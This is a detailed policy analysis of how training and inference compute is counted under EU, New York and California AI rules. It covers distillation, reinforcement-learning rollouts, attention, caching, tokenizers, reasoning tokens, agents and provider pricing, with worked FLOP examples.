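Distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", can take very little compute for what it achieves. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and took 3% of the teacher's training compute. The compute behind a student comes from training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce the outputs the student copies.

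The Commission lets developers leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. Suppose the illustrative model is the teacher and the student has 20 billion active parameters. Training the student on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and running the teacher over the same text takes 2 × 10^24. The student's total is then 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold. If the 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher also counted, the total would be 1.4 × 10^25, above the threshold.

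*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), written by lawyers for Technology's Legal Edge, reads the guidelines differently. It concludes that the original model's compute counts toward a distilled or compressed variant, at least when deciding whether the variant is a general-purpose model. The Commission gives this reading some support, since it treats everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of one life cycle and mentions distillation as a technique that blurs where one model ends and another begins.

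The lawyers are surely right about a compressed copy, which has the same parameters stored less precisely. The annex is more specific about a student with its own parameters, and it exempts the teacher's training even where teacher and student count as the same model. A developer that relies on the lower figure should still record its reasons.

### Counting from chip time

Developers may also calculate compute from hardware. The European Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. This works well for pre-training but can be very inaccurate for reinforcement learning, because chips achieve a much smaller share of their peak speed when they generate text.

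Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in training and 10% in generation, the reinforcement learning in the example needs about 2.5 million chip-hours for training and 3.4 million for generation. A developer that applied the 40% figure to all 5.9 million hours would get 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The correct figure is 4.8 × 10^24, so the estimate is 75% too high and well outside the permitted margin. The developer should calculate each phase separately and add the results.

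Recomputation can also inflate the count. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them repeats the forward pass, so the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of the six in the usual formula. The Commission allows developers to leave out the extra two. A developer that counted every operation its chips performed, without subtracting the recomputation, would report 1.28 × 10^25 operations for training that should count as 9.6 × 10^24.

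### The wording in California and New York

New York's statute, as the New York State Senate publishes it, counts the compute of the first training run plus that of "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Orrick describes California's rule in almost the same words. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York took its amended definition nearly verbatim from California.

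Both laws therefore count reinforcement learning, but neither specifies what it includes. The natural reading includes generation, since computing "for" reinforcement learning must include producing the attempts that the model learns from. If the developer in the example used ten times as much computing at every stage, its total would be 9.6 × 10^25 without generation and 1.08 × 10^26 with it, so whether the state laws applied would depend on whether generation counts.

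Synthetic data is harder to classify. A developer that uses an older model to write text before pre-training begins hasn't modified anything, so that computing would count only if it were part of "the original training run". A court could decide that either way. Cooley reports that New York's amendments removed the RAISE Act's original clause on distillation, so a student model now has to exceed 10^26 itself to be covered. The removal also makes it difficult to argue that the teacher's compute should count towards the student's.

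The state laws count both integer and floating-point operations, whereas the EU Act refers only to floating-point operations. The Commission wants every operation counted equally whatever its floating-point precision, so generating rollouts in a low-precision format does not reduce the count. If a developer generated them in integer arithmetic, which some chips support, the state laws would clearly count those operations, but it is debatable whether the EU Act would.

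### Modifying another developer's model

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a company that modifies a model will pass the EU's one-third limit and become the provider of the modified model only in exceptional circumstances. Reinforcement learning has made passing the limit more likely.

The earlier version of the illustrative model took 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so the limit for modifying it is 4 × 10^24. If another company downloads it and repeats the same reinforcement learning, the modification uses 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP excluding generation, which is just below the limit. Including generation raises the total to 4.8 × 10^24, which makes the company the provider of a model with systemic risk. The broader count, which includes generation, probably applies because the original model is over 10^25.

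A smaller original model gives an odder result. Suppose the company adds the same 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to a model that took 6 × 10^24, which is under the systemic-risk threshold. The company becomes a provider because it has used far more than a third of the original compute. Under the annex, developers who build on existing parameters should also count the compute that went into them, so the new model's total is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold. The company would then have systemic-risk duties that the original developer never had. This conclusion depends on the annex, because the guidelines' section on modifiers discusses only original models that already have systemic risk.

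If a company neither knows nor can estimate how much compute the original model took, the European Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold. The limit is then 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other. For a model without systemic risk that took 6 × 10^24, this fallback is 60 times lower than the true limit of 2 × 10^24. A company in this position therefore has good reason to estimate the original compute, which it can often do from the number of parameters and training tokens.

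Companies that have duties because they modified a model have narrower ones than the original developer. Their documentation needs to cover only the modification, and their copyright policy and summary of training data need to cover only the data used for it. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's own service, it can be unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor, which would usually point to the developer. The guidelines don't say whether several modifications that each fall below the one-third threshold are added together.

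### How much compute goes to reinforcement learning

These distinctions mattered little when reinforcement learning took a few per cent of the total compute. Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an early case of a much larger share. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) cites a report that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and puts the post-training at about 10^26 FLOP. The total would then be around 2 × 10^26 FLOP, about twice the American threshold, while pre-training alone would be at about the threshold.

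The share of this compute spent on generation is unknown. If the estimate includes generation in the same proportion as the worked example, generating the rollouts took about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the EU threshold for systemic risk.

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training, the kind of reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through problems, was growing tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. Growth in reasoning training was therefore at least 250-fold a year, which couldn't continue once reinforcement learning needed as many chips as pre-training. That makes it a poor basis for estimating reinforcement learning's share of training compute in today's models. The Cantonese project's heavy use of reinforcement learning in 2026 is also a poor guide, because the project started from small models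 that someone else had pre-trained.

Epoch AI's main criticism of thresholds is that they add together operations that don't contribute equally to a model's abilities. It compares GPT-4o with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% at its high-effort setting, although the reasoning training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Epoch AI thinks using the same compute for more pre-training would have changed the score very little. It partly acknowledges the comparison's weaknesses. OpenAI hasn't confirmed that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and o1 also used more inference compute to answer each question, so training doesn't explain the whole gain.

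The example of Grok 4 suggests that a rule should not give reinforcement learning extra weight. Ord observes that the model's enormous post-training doesn't seem to have improved its performance much, perhaps because reinforcement learning is so inefficient at that scale. The first operations spent on reasoning training seem to improve performance a great deal and later ones much less, so any fixed weight would soon be wrong. Counting every operation equally is crude but feasible for developers.

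Epoch AI also criticizes compute thresholds for leaving out synthetic data, distillation and reward models. This criticism was fair for the revoked US order, which left out synthetic data. It is only partly fair for the EU rules, which count the compute used to generate private synthetic data and probably count running the teacher and reward models. They omit the compute used to train those models, which can be large. Epoch AI's own published estimates also leave out synthetic data, so they can be lower than the legal total for the same model.

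### User conversations and later training

The hardest item to classify is text that a model wrote for customers and the developer later used for training. The compute that generated the text was ordinary serving at the time, but the text fits the Commission's description of private synthetic data once the developer trains on it.

Counting rejected answers as training could add a very large amount of compute. The service described earlier, with its 100 million users, uses 7.3 × 10^24 FLOP a year to answer them. Suppose the developer trains its next model on the most useful 1% of those answers, which takes only 2.2 × 10^23 FLOP. If the other 99% are treated as rejected samples, like the 90 in the Commission's example, the whole year of serving counts towards the new model and by itself reaches nearly three-quarters of the EU threshold.

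That can't be what the Commission intended. The recital behind its rule concerns activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", but the developer would have answered those customers whether or not it trained another model. The state laws support the same reading, since the computing was "for" serving when it took place. The better test is therefore why the developer ran the model at the time.

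A purpose test leaves some cases unsettled. If a service shows a user two answers and asks which is better, the extra answer exists mainly to produce training data and ought to count. A free service offered largely to collect conversations would have a mixed purpose. Neither the Commission nor the state legislatures have addressed these cases, so a developer near a threshold would be wise to calculate its total with and without such inference and record the difference.

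Training after release is clearer, at least in the EU. The European Commission tells providers to monitor compute throughout a model's life cycle, and it treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, although the recital's phrase "prior to deployment" might suggest that the count stops at release. A developer that releases the illustrative model at 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP and keeps training it on new rollouts must notify the Commission once it knows the total will pass 10^25.

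## Measuring the compute of one query

A charge on inference or a threshold based on serving would depend on how many FLOP a provider uses to answer its customers. The provider can calculate that number from the model's design or from how long its chips ran. The two results should be close if the data are good, but careless assumptions can make them differ by a factor of ten. A rule can prevent most of that difference by specifying the assumptions in advance.

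### Counting from the model's design

The two operations per active parameter in the earlier examples are one multiplication and one addition for each token. The model also compares each token with the earlier tokens in the prompt and the answer, which together make up its context. This step is called attention, and it takes more arithmetic as the context gets longer. For a query with m input tokens and n output tokens, the total is roughly:

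F ≈ 2 × N × (m + n) + 2 × L × w × (m + n)²

Here F is the number of operations and N is the number of active parameters. L is the number of layers, the stages each token passes through in turn, and w is the width of the attention calculation, or how many numbers represent a token in each layer. The formula simplifies a more exact one in *What Does a Token Cost?* (Du, Han and colleagues, 2026). The squared term comes from pairing each token with every earlier one. A text of 1,500 tokens contains about 1,500² ÷ 2 such pairs, and each pair takes 4 × L × w operations, half to compare the two tokens and half to use the result.

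The ordinary query in these examples has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. For the illustrative model, the first term is 2 × 100 billion × 1,500, or 3 × 10^14 FLOP, two-thirds of which is for reading the prompt. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* estimates 10^14 FLOP for a 500-token answer from a model of the same size, because it treats the compute for reading a short typed question as negligible. Both figures are reasonable, so a rule has to state whether input counts.

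Calculating the attention term requires the model's number of layers, L, and its width, w. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard design, in which N is about 12 × L × w², so a model with 83 layers and a width of 10,000 has almost exactly 100 billion parameters. In that model, attention adds 3.7 × 10^12 FLOP to the ordinary query, or about 1%. Choosing each output token from a vocabulary of 200,000 adds about 2% to the compute for that token, unless N already includes the parameters involved. A rule could leave out both amounts for a query this short.

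The formula leaves out the backward pass, which makes up four of the six operations per parameter used in training. *CWM* (2025), which describes an open model for writing code, explains that the backward pass involves two calculations, each taking about as much arithmetic as the forward pass. One calculates how the error depends on each parameter, and the other how it depends on each layer's input. A provider doesn't update the parameters when answering a customer, so it needs neither calculation.

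Specialists use different constants. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy used in inference, applies six operations per parameter to the forward pass alone. That would put the ordinary query at 9 × 10^14 FLOP, three times the correct figure. A rule that told providers to use "standard accounting" would allow this mistake, so the rule should state the constant.

### When the context is long

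Attention stops being negligible when a user uploads a long document. The table keeps the answer at 500 tokens and lengthens the prompt.

| Input tokens | Parameter term (FLOP) | Attention term (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Attention's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 3.0 × 10^14 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 2.1 × 10^15 | 1.8 × 10^14 | 2.3 × 10^15 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 × 10^16 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 3.7 × 10^16 | 45% |
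| 1,000,000 | 2.0 × 10^17 | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 89% |

The two terms are equal when the whole text is 12 times as long, in tokens, as the model is wide, or 120,000 tokens here. Kaplan and colleagues cite this comparison as their reason for leaving attention out of their training estimates, since their contexts were about 1,000 tokens long.

The European Commission seems to have copied the test incorrectly. A footnote in its annex on training compute compares a twelfth of the context length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. By that test, a developer could ignore attention in the illustrative model until the context reached 1.2 trillion tokens. The error matters little in a rule about training because, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) notes, developers use short contexts for most of training. If a legislature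 copied the footnote into a rule about serving, providers could leave out nearly half the compute of a query with a 100,000-token prompt.

Published formulas also differ in the size of the attention term. Du and colleagues count four operations for each pair of tokens, per layer and per unit of width, as does *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026). Ellis-Mohr and colleagues count two. Counting two instead of four lowers the total by less than 1% for the ordinary query and by 23% for the query with the 100,000-token prompt.

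The formula may be wrong for the longest prompts. Google offers contexts of a million tokens or more, and Epoch AI infers from this that the company has almost certainly found a way to keep compute from growing with the square of the length. One such method is sparse attention, in which the model attends to only selected earlier tokens. A rule could require providers to count the operations the model actually performs, which would reward efficient designs but force each provider to document its own formula. Or it could prescribe the standard formula for everyone, which would be easier to check but would greatly overstate some totals.

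### Counting from chip time

The second method starts with the chips that served the queries:

F = (G × t × H × U) ÷ Q

G is the number of chips, t is the time they ran in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips achieved, and Q is the number of queries they processed. The product G × t × H × U, before dividing by Q, is the European Commission's hardware formula for training.

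A server with eight H100 chips running for an hour at 10% utilisation performs 8 × 3,600 × 989 trillion × 0.1, or about 2.8 × 10^18 operations. If it answers 9,500 ordinary queries in that hour, each accounts for 3 × 10^14 operations, the same as by the first method.

An equal division is fair only when the queries are alike. Suppose another server answers 121 ordinary queries and one with a 100,000-token prompt, which takes as much arithmetic as all the others together. Dividing equally gives every query about 6 × 10^14 FLOP, which is about twice what an ordinary query used and a sixtieth of what the long one used. The provider could instead divide the total in proportion to the first method's estimate for each query, but it would still need to know the model's design.

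Utilisation is the weak point of this method. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) defines it in the usual way, as the operations the model requires divided by the most the chips could have done in the time. A provider that calculates U this way has already counted the operations, so the hardware method adds no independent evidence. The provider could instead use counters built into the chips, but these would also count overheads such as padding, which the first method leaves out. Otherwise, it has to assume a value.

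An assumed utilisation rate can be badly wrong. Epoch AI assumes 10% for serving, compared with 30–50% for training, and supports the serving figure with prices. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, would cost about 22 cents per million tokens to run on fully used H100s rented at $2 an hour, but providers charged $3.50 on average. If they made no profit, utilisation was around 6%, and if they made any profit, it was higher. These prices are fair evidence for a rough average in 2024 and 2025, but weak evidence about a particular server.

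How much of a chip's peak arithmetic is used depends on whether it is processing a prompt or writing an answer. A chip can process the tokens of a prompt together, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. Writing an answer is slower because the chip spends more time waiting for memory. Providers reduce that waiting by batching queries, so that one reading of the parameters serves many customers at once. In Liu's example, a large DeepSeek model writes 64 answers together on Nvidia's H20, a chip made for export to China. The memory is 80% busy, but the arithmetic units reach only 12% of their peak. The H100 can do about eight times as much arithmetic for each byte it reads, so the same work would use roughly 1.5% of its peak.

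At the other extreme, *ConfluxServe* (2026) mixes prompt-reading with answer-writing on an H100 running a small model, which raises utilisation from about 16% to 75% or 90%, depending on how long users will wait for each token. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) notes that limits on this wait restrict how much a provider can batch. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues say in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* that public energy estimates often overlook how efficiently large services run.

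Batching changes the chip time behind a query but hardly changes its FLOP. Idle time has a similar effect, because a chip does no arithmetic while it waits for queries. If the eight-chip server answers only 950 queries in a quiet hour, its utilisation is about 1% and each query still takes 3 × 10^14 FLOP. A rule that assumed 10% utilisation for every hour would count each of those queries as 3 × 10^15 FLOP. A rule that allows the hardware method should therefore require utilisation to be measured over exactly the hours it counts, including idle ones. Legislators who want to hold providers responsible for reserved but unused chips should state that they are regulating capacity.

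### Experts, caches and draft models

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, called experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses eight of the 128 experts in each layer, and Du and colleagues count only those eight. If a rule used the term "parameters" instead of "active parameters", the count for DeepSeek-V3 would be 18 times as high, because the model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token.

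Memory traffic can mislead an outsider trying to estimate a query's compute, because different tokens in a batch use different experts. Liu calculates that a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts in a layer that has 256 and uses eight per token. The chips then read most of the model's parameters at each step, but the arithmetic for each token involves only the parameters active for that token.

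Caching causes larger differences between queries that look alike. When a model processes a prompt, the provider can store the intermediate results that attention uses and reuse them when a later query begins with the same text. If 800 of the ordinary query's 1,000 input tokens are in the cache, the model processes only 700 tokens, and the total falls from 3 × 10^14 to about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP.

The saving is much larger for a long document. Suppose a user has uploaded a document of 100,000 tokens and asks a 100-token follow-up question, which the model answers in 500 tokens. If the document is still in the cache, the follow-up takes about 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP, little more than the ordinary query. Well over half of that is attention, because the model must still compute attention between each new token and the document. If the cache has expired, the same question takes 3.7 × 10^16 FLOP, more than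 a hundred times as much, although the customer gets the same answer.

Prices reflect some of this. *Tokens* (Ward, 2026) puts the price of a fresh input token at ten or more times that of a cached one. In Ward's records of 1.55 billion tokens from an AI coding tool, the model's output made up only 16% of what the work would have cost at Claude Opus 5 prices, and storing and rereading cached text made up the rest. Counting every cached token at the full rate would greatly overstate the compute used for this kind of work. The sensible rule is to count the compute for tokens the model processes afresh, including their attention to cached text. The rule also has to specify how to allocate the compute for the first reading when thousands of customers share the same cached instructions. Assigning it to the first query is simple but arbitrary, so a monthly total for the whole service would be better.

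With speculative decoding, a provider does more arithmetic to finish sooner. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together and discards any that fail. Suppose the illustrative model has to check 700 proposed tokens to produce the 500 in the answer, and the draft model has 1 billion parameters. The ordinary query then takes about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP, 14% more than without drafting. The amount of wasted arithmetic depends on how well the provider chooses the length of each draft. When Du and colleagues gave a drafting system advance information about where the two models would agree, it proposed 33% fewer tokens than a system with a fixed draft length, at similar accuracy.

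A rule could count every operation, including those on rejected tokens, or only the operations needed for the tokens delivered. The second method seems better for a charge, because the provider can calculate the total without logging each rejected draft and has no reason to avoid a technique that makes better use of its chips. Counting every operation is more accurate for measuring how much computation took place.

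Some services let different models write different parts of an answer. The same study found that a model with 0.5 billion parameters could predict 92–95% of the tokens in answers from one with 72 billion, as long as it saw the correct text up to each point. When it wrote whole answers alone, it scored 54 percentage points lower, so a provider can't just substitute it for the larger model. A provider that switches between models needs to count each one's compute separately, and a rule should not let it apply the smallest model's figure to the whole answer.

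### Precision, images and video

Providers often run models with less precise numbers, which use less memory and allow faster arithmetic. The H100's peak is 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers. The first method gives the same FLOP for both, as does the European Commission's approach, which counts operations equally at every precision. In the second method, H has to match the precision the chips used. Nvidia's specification sheet lists figures twice as high as these because Nvidia assumes the chip can skip some of the multiplications. Epoch AI halves the listed figures to remove that assumption. The same chip can therefore have a stated peak of 989, 1,979 or nearly 4,000 trillion operations a second. A rule should name the precision and exclude the skipped multiplications, because otherwise a provider and an auditor could differ fourfold without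 either making an arithmetic error.

Images that a user supplies usually become tokens, so the ordinary formula applies. Images that a service generates often come from a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and refines the whole picture over many passes. The provider has to multiply the operations in one pass by the number of passes. With invented but plausible figures of 10 billion parameters, 4,000 image patches and 30 passes, one image takes 2 × 10 billion × 4,000 × 30, or 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP, not counting attention. That is eight times the ordinary query, and the service may bill it as a single image.

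A short video has far more patches than an image, and attention between frames can add much more compute. When the Commission estimated the training compute of an image model, it used the hardware method, multiplying 200,000 chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and an assumed utilisation of 50%. A rule covering generated images and video would have to prescribe either that method or a count of passes, and specify whether the count includes supporting models such as the one that interprets the user's request.

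### Why tokens are a poor substitute across models

Providers already count tokens for billing. Within one model, token counts are a fairly good substitute for FLOP if prompts are short and cached tokens are counted separately, since twice as many tokens take about twice as much arithmetic. The substitution fails between models of different sizes, as the earlier example of a flat token tax showed. The table applies the two-operations rule to three open models, released in 2024 and 2025, whose developers disclosed their active parameter counts.

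| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per token | FLOP for 1,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.0 × 10^10 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^10 | 1.1 × 10^14 |
| Illustrative model | Not specified | 100 billion | 2.0 × 10^11 | 3.0 × 10^14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 8.1 × 10^11 | 1.2 × 10^15 |

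Generating a token with Llama 3.1 405B takes about 80 times as much arithmetic as with gpt-oss-120b. Outsiders can only guess at the arithmetic per token for closed models. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o had between 100 billion and 400 billion total parameters, and it deliberately chose a high estimate of 100 billion for the active parameters.

The number of tokens in the same text also varies between models, because developers use tokenizers (programs that split text according to a fixed vocabulary) with different vocabularies. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (Roberts, Han and Albanie, 2026) compared ten tokenizers on eight kinds of text. The highest and lowest numbers of characters per token differed by about 20–50% for most kinds, and by 100% for strings of digits and for emojis.

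Token counts for the same computer code can also differ widely between tokenizers. Playcode, which sells coding tools, reports in *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* that one file came to 681 tokens with OpenAI's tokenizer and 1,178 with Anthropic's newest. The difference for English prose was about 40%.

*OckBench* (2025) found much less variation. When it ran mainstream tokenizers over one model's answers to its test questions, including long reasoning, the totals differed by at most 10%. The type of text probably explains part of the disagreement. Timing may explain more, because Anthropic changed its tokenizer afterwards. Anthropic said in its *Claude Opus 4.7* announcement that the same input could become up to 1.35 times as many tokens. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, Willison (2026) believed this was the first Claude model to change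 the tokenizer. He also quotes Anthropic's documentation, which says the same text becomes about 30% more tokens with the later Sonnet 5 than with Sonnet 4.6. Under a flat charge per token, a customer who switched from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 would owe about 30% more for sending the same text.

Differences between languages are larger. In November 2026, Silfverström sent the same sentences in five languages through the newest models from nine developers (*The Nordic token tax*, 2026). In encyclopedic text, Swedish took 32% to 68% more tokens than English, and Finnish took 56% to 100% more. The difference comes from the models' token vocabularies, since the Swedish translations were almost exactly as long as the English in characters, and a tokenizer built for Nordic languages needed only about 5% more tokens for them. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier research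 in which token counts varied between two- and fifteenfold across languages.

A model that splits a Swedish prompt into 35% more tokens performs about 35% more operations to process it, so a charge based on FLOP, like one based on tokens, would fall more heavily on Swedish speakers. Measuring text in characters would remove most of that difference, but a character count is an even less accurate measure of compute than a token count.

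A smaller model can also use less compute to read a text even if it splits the text into more tokens. Suppose a text becomes 1,000 tokens in the illustrative model and 1,350 in a model with 20 billion active parameters. Reading it takes 2 × 10^14 FLOP in the first model and 5.4 × 10^13 in the second. Charging by the token would make the total 35% higher for the smaller model, although it uses about a quarter of the compute.

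A provider can convert its token records into FLOP if, for each model, it records context length and counts fresh input, cached input and output tokens separately. This would be harder for outsiders, partly because the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini are closed and return only a token count, as *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports.

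## Counting reasoning, repeated attempts and agents

The ordinary query takes 3 × 10^14 FLOP because the illustrative model reads 1,000 tokens and goes straight to a 500-token answer. A 500-token answer to the same question can take many times as much compute if the model reasons at length first, or if the provider has it write several answers and keeps only one. It can take thousands of times as much if an agent makes many calls to produce it.

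### Longer reasoning

OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. If the illustrative model writes 20,000 of them before its 500-token answer, it processes 21,500 tokens in total. At two operations per active parameter for each token, that takes about 4.3 × 10^15 FLOP, roughly 14 times as much as the ordinary query.

Attention is negligible for the ordinary query, but here it adds 7.7 × 10^14 FLOP, which brings the total to 5.1 × 10^15 FLOP and the ratio to 17.

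Reasoning from earlier answers can also increase the computing needed for the next question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep this reasoning in the conversation by default, while earlier ones drop it. If the 20,000 reasoning tokens stay and the cache has expired, the model has to process them again, which takes another 4 × 10^15 FLOP.

### Repeated attempts

A provider can have the model answer the same question several times, then select one answer by majority vote or with a second model that scores them. If the prompt is cached, 16 attempts at the ordinary query use 9,000 tokens (1,000 for the prompt and 16 × 500 for the answers), or 1.8 × 10^15 FLOP, which is six times the compute of the original query. A scoring model of the same size that reads all 16 attempts would double this compute, whereas a majority vote adds almost nothing. If each attempt also uses 20,000 reasoning tokens, the 16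 attempts take 6.6 × 10^16 FLOP, about 220 times the ordinary query.

In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 used this method to score about 76% on the first ARC-AGI puzzle test with six attempts per puzzle and about 88% with 1,024. The 1,024 attempts took about 170 times as much compute as the six.

A rule has to specify whether the losing attempts count. The case for counting them is stronger than the case for counting a draft model's rejected tokens, because the losing attempts are part of how the provider gets a better answer.

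### Agents

Between calls to the model, an agent runs tools such as a web search or a code test and adds the results to the next prompt. Suppose an agent makes 300 calls and each one processes 20,000 new tokens, counting tool results, reasoning and everything else the model writes. The task then processes 6 million new tokens and uses about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 4,000 times as much as the ordinary query. This is a large but realistic task, since Anthropic's *Effort* mentions token budgets in the millions for coding work that lasts over half an hour.

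Attention makes up much more of the total when each call also refers back to 100,000 cached tokens of earlier work. It adds 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP, raising the total to 3.4 × 10^18, so a rule that excluded attention would leave out nearly two-thirds of the arithmetic.

Some agents direct others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a thousand subagents running on the illustrative model each processed 100,000 new tokens, they would use 2 × 10^19 FLOP, nearly 17 times as much as the 300-call task.

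These totals are still small compared with training compute. Training the illustrative model took as much compute as 10 million of the 300-call tasks. But Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, a 2026 conference poster, warns that the combined inference of agents can far exceed a model's training compute, which is plausible for a whole service.

Most of the tokens an agent sends are ones the model has already read, because each call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If an agent makes 50 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens, the model receives 2.55 million tokens, of which only 100,000 are new. The other 2.45 million, or 96%, can come from the cache. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026) measured nearly the same rate, 96.3%, over 2,700 runs of a coding agent on the open model Kimi K3.

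This rereading inflates comparisons based on tokens. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 500 software repairs and found that an average repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code and 3,500 times as many as a single reasoning question. The difference in FLOP was probably much smaller, since most of the agents' tokens came from the cache.

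### How the unit changes the result

The table shows seven ways of counting the three requests. It assumes that the model writes 2,000 of the 20,000 new tokens in each agent call, that each call also reads 100,000 cached tokens, and that the user sees only a 500-token report at the end. Prices are those of Claude Fable 5.2 and exclude the charge for storing text in the cache.

| Unit | Ordinary query | With reasoning | Agent task |
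|---|---|---|---|
| Visible output tokens | 500 | 500 (equal) | 500 (equal) |
| All output tokens | 500 | 20,500 (41×) | 600,000 (1,200×) |
| New tokens, input and output | 1,500 | 21,500 (14×) | 6 million (4,000×) |
| All tokens, including cached | 1,500 | 21,500 (14×) | 36 million (24,000×) |
| FLOP without attention | 3.0 × 10^14 | 4.3 × 10^15 (14×) | 1.2 × 10^18 (4,000×) |
| FLOP with attention | 3.0 × 10^14 | 5.1 × 10^15 (17×) | 3.4 × 10^18 (11,000×) |
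| List price | $0.028 | $0.83 (30×) | $73 (2,600×) |

Counting only visible output makes all three requests equal, so a provider could increase the work behind an answer a thousandfold without changing the count. Counting all output tokens puts the reasoning query at 41 times the ordinary one, although it used only 14 to 17 times the compute. The ratio is too high because the count omits the prompt, which accounts for two-thirds of the ordinary query's compute. New tokens are the best of the token counts, at least within one model and until the compute used for attention becomes large.

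Smékal's measurements show the same effect in real work. Output made up 2.7% of the tokens in those runs but 51.1% of the cost. The cache rate implies that output was about 43% of the new tokens, and so roughly 43% of the arithmetic, ignoring attention. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Bai and colleagues instead found that cache reads were the largest expense in every phase of a task. Smékal warns that the split depends on the price list and the cache rate, so neither result would be a safe basis for a conversion factor in a statute.

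### How providers bill in late 2026

The table gives standard prices per million tokens from OpenAI's and Google's price pages and Anthropic's *Pricing*. The Fable 5.2 price comes from its own page.

| Model | New input | Cached input | Output, including reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 |
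| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $0.075 | $3.75 |

All three companies charge for reasoning tokens at the output rate. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that customers pay for the full reasoning even if they see only a summary or nothing. The usage record returned with each answer lists reasoning tokens separately; in Anthropic's example, they make up 312 of 348 output tokens. Anthropic doesn't charge for writing the summary, so any inference used to write it doesn't appear on the bill. An OpenAI customer whose request reaches its token limit during reasoning can pay for thousands of tokens and receive no visible answer.

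Higher effort settings cost more only because the model uses more tokens. OpenAI's "pro" mode likewise charges the standard rate for all the tokens the model uses to produce an answer. Its older pro models instead had a higher price per token. OpenAI's *Pricing*, an earlier copy of the price list, shows GPT-5.5 Pro at six times the price of GPT-5.5. If the older models do similar extra work without adding it to the token count, a rule based on billed tokens would count that work for the new mode but not for the older models.

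Token records are a better guide to compute than the dollar amounts charged for them. Output from GPT-6 Astra costs $25 per million tokens for customers who can wait and $100 for those who want it fast. Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 January 2027. It also charges by the hour for keeping text in the cache, which uses memory but hardly any arithmetic. The input price for Google's third-generation Pro model doubles once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens, while Anthropic charges the same rate per token for prompts of up to a million.

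Tools add charges that aren't based on tokens. OpenAI and Anthropic charge $10 per thousand web searches. Google charges $14 per thousand after a free allowance and warns that one request can trigger several searches. Anthropic also charges $0.08 for each hour a hosted agent runs. For two of its older small models, OpenAI charges for a fixed 8,000 input tokens per search, so the token count on a bill may differ from the number the model processed.

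### Effort settings, routing and unpredictable totals

The effort levels that customers choose don't correspond to fixed amounts of compute. Anthropic offers five, from "low" to "max", and describes effort as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Claude may skip reasoning on an easy request even at the highest level. Effort also affects how many tools the model calls and, according to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, how many files it reads and how much it checks. A rule that counted only reasoning tokens would miss some of the compute added by higher effort.

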